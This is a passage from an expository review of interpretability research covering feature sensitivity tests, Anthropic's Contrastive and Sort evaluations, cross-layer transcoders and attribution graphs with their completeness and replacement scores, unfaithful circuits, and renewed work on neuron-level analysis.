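*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested four features for specificity but made only a basic check of sensitivity. In July 2024 Nicholas Turner, Jermyn and Joshua Batson went back to those four features. They searched a large body of ordinary text for examples of each concept, because a model asked to write examples might leave out the less obvious ones.

For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated how relevant the concept was to each, from 0 to 10. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed on such ratings, and manual checks were reassuring. Among snippets that scored 9 or 10, the researchers counted a feature as having detected the concept if it fired on any of the 128 tokens, which is a generous rule. They excluded the Golden Gate Bridge feature because the bridge is rare in ordinary text, so the search found too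 few snippets about it.

The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, did not fire on most of the snippets about their concepts. The brain sciences feature did not fire at all on a passage Claude had rated 10, about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. The tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat.

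These features still ranked in the top 0.1% to 10% of the dictionary by how many relevant snippets they fired on. The features ranked above them were often worse matches for the concept. The one that fired on the most brain science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, and the researchers couldn't interpret the one that fired on the most transit snippets. Tourist attractions were the only concept for which they found a feature that fired on every snippet rated 9 or above, and that feature responds to the history of such places.

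One explanation is that several features share a concept, as the Arabic features did in 2023. The team found another feature that fires near the word "brain", often where the original does not. But they couldn't find combinations of interpretable features that accounted for all the clear examples. They advised caution in describing features, because a feature may be "subtly related to a concept rather than fully representing that concept".

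As with the automated scores, a poor result here may reflect a label that is too broad rather than an unreliable feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided labels. They showed a language model 15 pieces of text that activate a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the feature.

The study tested 2,061 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and most did well. Of the 1,347 with high automated interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the features had really missed texts they should have fired on, people compared 62 of the missed texts with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from text that activates the feature, compared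 with 83% of real examples.

This result is much better than Anthropic's and suggests that broad labels caused a good part of the July failures. But Tian and colleagues excluded the features most likely to score poorly. They dropped features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions made up 79% of the features they sampled from the widest SAEs. Among the remaining features, average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider.

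Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each token. To measure a feature's sensitivity, they paraphrased text on which it fired and checked whether it still did. The features they call rare are active 0.5% to 5% of the time, far more often than the ones Tian and colleagues excluded for rarity. When Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 on GPT-2, the reconstruction error of their widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89, but the average sensitivity of the rare features also fell, from 0.645 to 0.497. Their explanation is that a larger k leaves more features with nearly equal scores around the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push one out. With k fixed, the number of features in the dictionary made little difference to sensitivity. This seems at odds with Tian and colleagues' finding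 about width, although Huang and colleagues used far smaller dictionaries.

### The Contrastive and Sort evals

By August 2024 the team had two automated tests of interpretability. In both, Claude sees examples of text that activate a feature, with the most active tokens marked, and uses them to predict when the feature fires. Neither test needs a written explanation of the feature.

The Contrastive eval goes as follows:

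1. Claude takes a concept from a list of about a hundred, which runs from photosynthesis to sham elections, and writes two sentences. The first involves the concept and the second doesn't, but they are otherwise as similar as possible.
2. The researchers run the model on both and find features that are active on one sentence and not on the other.
3. The judge sees a feature's examples and the two sentences, and guesses which sentence activated it. Guessing at random would be right half the time.

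Suppose the concept is the taste of coffee. One sentence might describe a man enjoying the taste of his coffee before work, and the other the same man enjoying the quiet of his garden. If a feature's examples are all about hot drinks and it fired on the first sentence, the judge should get it right. If it fired only on the second, the judge will probably get it wrong, which lowers the feature's score because its examples don't explain its behavior. The team had often seen features behave this way, such as a "flower" feature that fired on a description of one kind of flower but not another. The score is either a plain average or one weighted toward strong activations.

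In the Sort eval, the judge sees the strongest examples for two features and must say which of the two a further piece of text activates. For example, the first feature's examples might be about baking bread and the second's about sailing. A passage about kneading dough would be easy to place. But if the bread feature also fires on tax law and the further text is about tax law, the judge can only guess. The test therefore penalises features with second meanings that don't appear in their strongest examples. It can also show whether two closely related features, such as one for bread and one for cakes, are distinguishable in practice.

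The August update describes both tests as measuring only one notion of interpretability. They also share a weakness with the 2023 automated scores, because single-token features would be easy to predict in either test.

### Comparing six kinds of SAE

The team built the tests to find out whether several new kinds of SAE had better features. Outside researchers had proposed these SAEs, which achieved a better trade-off between L0 and MSE. But some of the designs target L0 more directly than the L1 penalty does, so a better L0 was not convincing evidence of better features.

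Templeton, Tom Conerly and colleagues compared six kinds of SAE, including the original design, on a medium-sized model. They trained their standard SAE, which had about 260,000 features, on 400 million tokens and used Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. They adapted the main idea of each proposal to their own setup, so the results apply more to those ideas than to the published versions.

The newer designs beat the original and scored about the same as one another. The researchers warned against reading much into the small differences between them, which their tests probably couldn't resolve. They suggested choosing between the new designs on other grounds, such as ease of use or how well they scale. The result still let the team adopt one of them with less fear of repeating the tanh episode.

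Anthropic has kept using Claude as a judge. In June 2026 the company compared an ordinary SAE with one trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. One criterion was how well a set of features could identify a particular turn among ten.

### Metrics chosen to agree with the loss

The August comparison has a problem because the team chose its metrics using the loss, the proxy that a measure of interpretability was supposed to check. To find which of its many candidate metrics were reliable, the team trained ordinary SAEs with different numbers of features and for different lengths of time, plotted each metric against the loss, and kept three that tracked it.

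If adding features past some point lowered the loss but made the features less interpretable, a metric that detected this would have worsened as the loss improved, and the team would have discarded it as unreliable. The surviving metrics' agreement with the loss is therefore not evidence that the loss tracks interpretability.

The researchers acknowledged "a strong prior, based on previous experiments" that a lower loss means better features, and they judged each metric by whether it could detect that improvement. This is a reasonable way to weed out noisy metrics, because a metric that can't distinguish a fully trained SAE from a barely trained one isn't much use if everything else suggests that the fully trained one is better. They had also run sanity checks on both tests while developing them.

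The comparison of designs is less circular than the choice of metrics, because the new designs could have scored worse than the original, as the tanh features would presumably have done in February. The team chose the metrics by varying the size and training time of one design, then applied them to new designs with different penalties, whose training losses aren't directly comparable. But the researchers also took the new designs' success as "validating our method of analysis", which assumes the new designs really were better. Ratings by people who didn't know which SAE a feature came from, like Jermyn's in 2023, would have been a more independent check.

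The prior now looks less reliable. It covered the case of adding features to an SAE, which Tian and colleagues later studied. They found that sensitivity tends to fall as the dictionary grows, even though larger dictionaries usually reconstruct better. A metric that measured sensitivity their way could well have failed the August selection.

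## Transcoders and attribution graphs (2025 to 2026): counting what features miss

When researchers use features to explain how a model reached an answer, they have to account for the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, because a step in the computation may lie there. They can ignore that part if they only want to know what a feature responds to. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that an SAE's errors disturbed a model more than random errors of the same size did, so researchers can't assume that a small reconstruction error is harmless.

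In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on a small Pythia model and looked for the features that mattered most to a given output. They also included error nodes, which carry whatever each SAE failed to reconstruct, so that features and error nodes together account for all of the activations. But error nodes are hard to interpret. Anthropic pointed out in its April 2024 update that an SAE with no features would also give a sparse circuit, made only of error nodes. Sparsity is therefore a poor measure of such a circuit unless researchers also count how much of it runs through error nodes.

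### From SAEs to transcoders

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, in which neurons process the information at each token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explained that SAE features make it hard to trace a computation through an MLP layer because a feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They instead used transcoders, which are sparse networks that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the layer, whereas an SAE only describes what the activations contain.

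Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

Here a_k is the vector of feature activations at layer k. Models often represent the same information in several consecutive layers, and a single cross-layer feature can replace the separate features at each of those layers.

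The team trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's small production model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP layer with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. Matching the original model's output this way is difficult because errors in early layers feed into later ones. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The sample included only tokens that the original predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence. The match rate is probably higher on ordinary text, which also includes easier tokens.

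### Making the output match

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer very well. For a single prompt, the team therefore corrects it:

1. Run the original model and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the factors it uses to normalise activations.
2. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the real MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant.
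3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The output now matches the original exactly, but it would with any transcoder, even one with no features. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are good.

Freezing attention and normalisation also makes the direct effects between features linear. If feature s has activation a_s and connects to feature t with weight w, it contributes a_s × w to t's input, and t's total input is the sum of such contributions. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges between tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges because the part of a layer's output that the features miss still affects later features. They have no incoming edges because the method computes them by subtraction, which doesn't show what in the prompt produced them.

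### The completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph depends on error nodes. They first take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the weights of the edges into each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output.

The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from tokens or features instead of error nodes, with more influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes.

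Take an invented graph with one chain, in which the prompt's tokens activate feature A, A activates feature B, and B promotes the output:

| Node | Input from tokens or features | Input from error nodes | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Feature B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Feature A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.72) = 0.76

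replacement = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

Completeness is fairly high because each node gets at least half its input from non-error nodes. But almost two thirds of the influence on the output starts at error nodes along the chain. The replacement score is also lower for longer chains. If there were another feature between B and the output that also got 80% of its input from features, replacement would fall to 0.29, while completeness would rise slightly to 0.78.

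That helps explain a result from the 18-layer model. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones.

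A graph made only of error nodes would score 0 on both measures, so the scores address the problem Anthropic raised in 2024. But they don't measure interpretability, because they count every feature as explained, whether or not anyone knows what it means. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses stricter versions that count only features sorted into groups, so someone or something must at least have interpreted them.

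The pruned graphs that people read also explain less than the full ones. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the team removes the less influential nodes and counts them as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70.

A better score does not always mean a lower reconstruction error. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used these scores on 300 conversations to compare features trained partly on whole turns with ordinary per-token features averaged over each turn afterwards. The turn-trained features scored better, although their model had a slightly higher per-token error (0.167 against 0.162).

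### Judging the features

To evaluate the features themselves, Ameisen and colleagues still relied heavily on their own judgment. They also reused the Sort and Contrastive evals, in which Claude predicts when a feature fires. Features from cross-layer transcoders scored higher on both evals than features from per-layer transcoders, and both kinds scored clearly higher than neurons with their weak activations set to zero. Scores also rose with transcoder size, but that is weaker evidence, since the team had originally kept these evals because they tracked the training loss.

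Arithmetic was a rare case where the team could check its labels, because it could run all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature fired. Several labels based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, the researchers had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expected labels in vaguer areas, such as refusals, to be worse.

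Features were also narrower than their labels. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A real "say during" feature would be active on all of them, but the team found no such feature. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. The researchers deal with this by manually grouping related features in their graphs, but they did not try to measure how good the groups are.

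### Testing graphs against the real model

An attribution graph describes the corrected replacement, so any conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested such hypotheses on Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph shows a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, which makes the result more convincing.

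Other predictions matched the results less closely. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along separate paths, one for the last digit and another for the rough size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku gave 98, as though it had added 9 to itself in the last place. By the same pattern, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

The team also ran broader tests on the research model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the changes in later features with the influence the graph assigned. The Spearman correlation was 0.72. This is weaker evidence for the graph than it seems, because direct effects are nearly certain to agree. With attention frozen, the graph and the experiment calculate them from the same weights. Only the indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, test the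 graph.

The team also made the same change to the original model and to its corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph is therefore a better guide to neighbouring steps than to a long chain of reasoning, although the chains are what make the graphs interesting. The case studies didn't expose this weakness because their tests were mostly coarser. The team changed whole groups of features, often by large amounts, and usually reported results for the choice of layers with the biggest effect.

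Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. The figure is an impression, not a measured success rate, and the published cases come from that quarter. They say that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some failures are visible in the graph. When Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. Failures involving attention are harder to notice. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, this gap doesn't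 appear as an error node or lower either score.

Later work has partly filled this gap. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, April 2025) described early attempts to study attention superposition, in which a single behaviour may be spread over several parts of an attention layer. That July, Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the result to attribution graphs. Outside Anthropic, the OpenMOSS group has built replacement models with both transcoders and interpretable attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can now generate graphs for these models.

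### A small error and the wrong mechanism

Even a transcoder with no error could misrepresent how a model works, because different methods can produce the same answers. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example. The model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, handling each number separately. A transcoder trained on random lists learns this method.

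Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this list and outputs the whole answer. This reduces the sparsity penalty, because one feature is active instead of three. The answer is correct, but the transcoder computes it differently from the real model. Increasing the first number changes only the first output in the real model, but it increases all three through the memorised feature.

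A test that changes the input can reveal this, but reconstruction error can't. Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to match both the layer's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature. Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where superposition blurs those responses.

SAEs are less prone to this problem. If an SAE's features are clean and reconstruct the activations, they validly describe what the activations contain, even if they are awkward for explaining computation. Using transcoders involves a stronger claim, and Olah thinks Anthropic's researchers, himself included, underestimated how big a change that was.

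Cross-layer transcoders may be particularly prone to hiding intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew, and found that the transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts while the outputs still matched. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar on a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another across many layers, but the cross-layer graph hid this.

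This makes the replacement score harder to interpret. Cross-layer transcoders do well on it partly because they shorten paths. A shorter path is a fair simplification if the original model only repeats information from layer to layer, but if the model takes several real steps, it can raise the score while misdescribing the computation. The perturbation tests don't clearly favour either design, since the two kinds of transcoder had similar cosine similarities. Larger cross-layer transcoders showed signs of being slightly less faithful, even though they reconstructed the activations better.

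Outside replications have been fairly supportive. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, concluded that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure with limited human guidance, but reported hints that sparse models may divide up a mechanism differently. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes an open library for building and testing attribution graphs. Its developers have tried the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

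More broadly, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. Anthropic used a control of this kind in 2023, the shuffled transformer. The graph comparisons in *Circuit Tracing* use per-layer transcoders and neurons as baselines. These comparisons can show that one method beats another, but not how convincing a graph of a random model would look.

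### The return to neurons

Anthropic has also looked for alternatives to transcoders. In July 2025 it investigated sparse mixtures of linear transforms, and in May 2026 it described training Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language. Other researchers have gone back to neurons. Neurons are part of the model itself, so a graph that includes all of them has no reconstruction error and can't have learned a different mechanism from the model's. People used to object that nobody could read such a graph.

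*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did much worse than transcoders. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because *Circuit Tracing* compared neurons with transcoders instead of SAEs, and discarded weak neuron activations. Ameisen and colleagues also expected graphs made from raw neurons to give plenty of insight.

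In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with tests in which neurons were sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, then published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), in which they measured what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

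One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by those texts alone, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

Anthropic's earlier comparisons would probably have given this neuron a low score. In the 2023 ratings, only 3 of the 14 points depended directly on output effects, and the automated comparison in 2024 also relied on the text that activates each unit. Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that part of the gap between features and neurons came from looking mainly at inputs. It doesn't show that the gap has disappeared, because the 1% figure covers only neurons and comes from a different kind of model. The figure also counts what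 a neuron does on a single occasion, so the neuron could still play different roles in different texts.

In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
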